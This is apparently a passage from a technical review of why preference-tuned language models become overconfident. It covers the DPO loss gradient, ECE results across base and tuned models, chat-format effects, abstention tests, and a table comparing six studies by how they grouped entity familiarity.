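$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) < 0$$

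Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The slope is negative for every Δ, so favouring the preferred reply more strongly always reduces the loss, whether or not the model has knowledge to support that reply. The slope flattens as Δ grows, so the effect depends on how long training lasts.

In a test with Mistral 7B, the number of near-certain errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the preference data to 2,409 after eight. When the researchers capped the difference between the replies, the model made 1,559 such errors after eight passes, and its accuracy did not fall.

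In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. They tested six pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 academic subjects. Tuning raised the average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19, and adding the chat format raised it to 0.22. Before the chat format was added, the tuned models were also more accurate by an average of 3.7 percentage points, so a loss of knowledge does not explain their overconfidence.

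Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that changes to the model matter more than the format, but their counts don't support this for every model. When they removed the chat format, about half the increase in near-certain errors remained in Mistral 7B, a third in Qwen3 8B and only 15% in Llama 3 8B. The two papers' results may differ partly because they measured confidence differently. A small rise in average confidence barely changes the ECE but can push many answers over a threshold of 0.95. In Huang and colleagues' test, the base models also received two example questions that the tuned models did not.

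Confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each tuned model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

If confidence rises for all names, near-certain errors could become most common at moderate familiarity. Suppose a base model's wrong answers typically have a confidence of 0.3 for unseen names and 0.7 for moderately familiar ones, and post-training raises these to 0.7 and 0.96. Only the errors about moderately familiar names would then pass a threshold of 0.95, even though confidence rose more for unseen names. Neither paper tested this with separate groups of unseen and moderately familiar names.

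Letting a model decline may remove few of these errors. In one test by Huang and colleagues, telling the model to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident removed only 5.6% of the near-certain errors, but about a third of the near-certain right answers. Repeating the question didn't help much either. Among near-certain answers, agreement between ten samples separated right from wrong barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen3 8B. This is partly because the comparison included only near-certain answers, which a model will usually repeat whether or not they are right.

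### Why the studies can't settle the comparison

The six studies grouped different things, and none included a separate band of unseen entities.

| Study | What it grouped or compared | How it read confidence | Could models decline? | Separate unseen band | Separate middle band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Wrong answers, by popularity of subject and answer and by co-occurrence | Average token probability | Analysis left out questions with no answer | No | No |
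| *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* | Responses, by popularity of the chosen option | Probability of the chosen letter | No, though one version included "None of the above" | No | Only for chosen options |
| Chauhan | All responses, by popularity of the subject | Token-based scores and agreement between answers | Grading counted a refusal as wrong on PopQA | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Near-certain errors, by page views of the subject, and base against tuned models | Geometric mean of token probabilities | Not invited in the main test | No | Several page-view bands, but a very broad peak |
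| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Base against tuned models | Option probabilities and ratings of each answer | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to culturally specific questions, by stated confidence | Model's own statement | Yes, counted separately | No | No |

Chauhan's middle group combines right and wrong answers, so it can't show how confident the wrong ones were. Huang and colleagues isolated the wrong answers, but their peak covers subjects with anywhere from ten to thousands of page views a month. Neither result shows whether wrong answers are more confident for moderately familiar entities than for unseen ones.

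The overconfidence gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If a model gets 40% of its answers right in the middle band, the gap there is at most 0.60, even if the model is always certain. For invented names, the gap equals the model's average confidence, because no answer about them is right. If that average were 0.74, as it was for wrong answers about basketball players' birthplaces, the gap would be wider than any possible gap in a band where the model gets more than 26% of its answers right. The middle band can have the widest gap only if the model is much less confident in its answers about names it has never seen.
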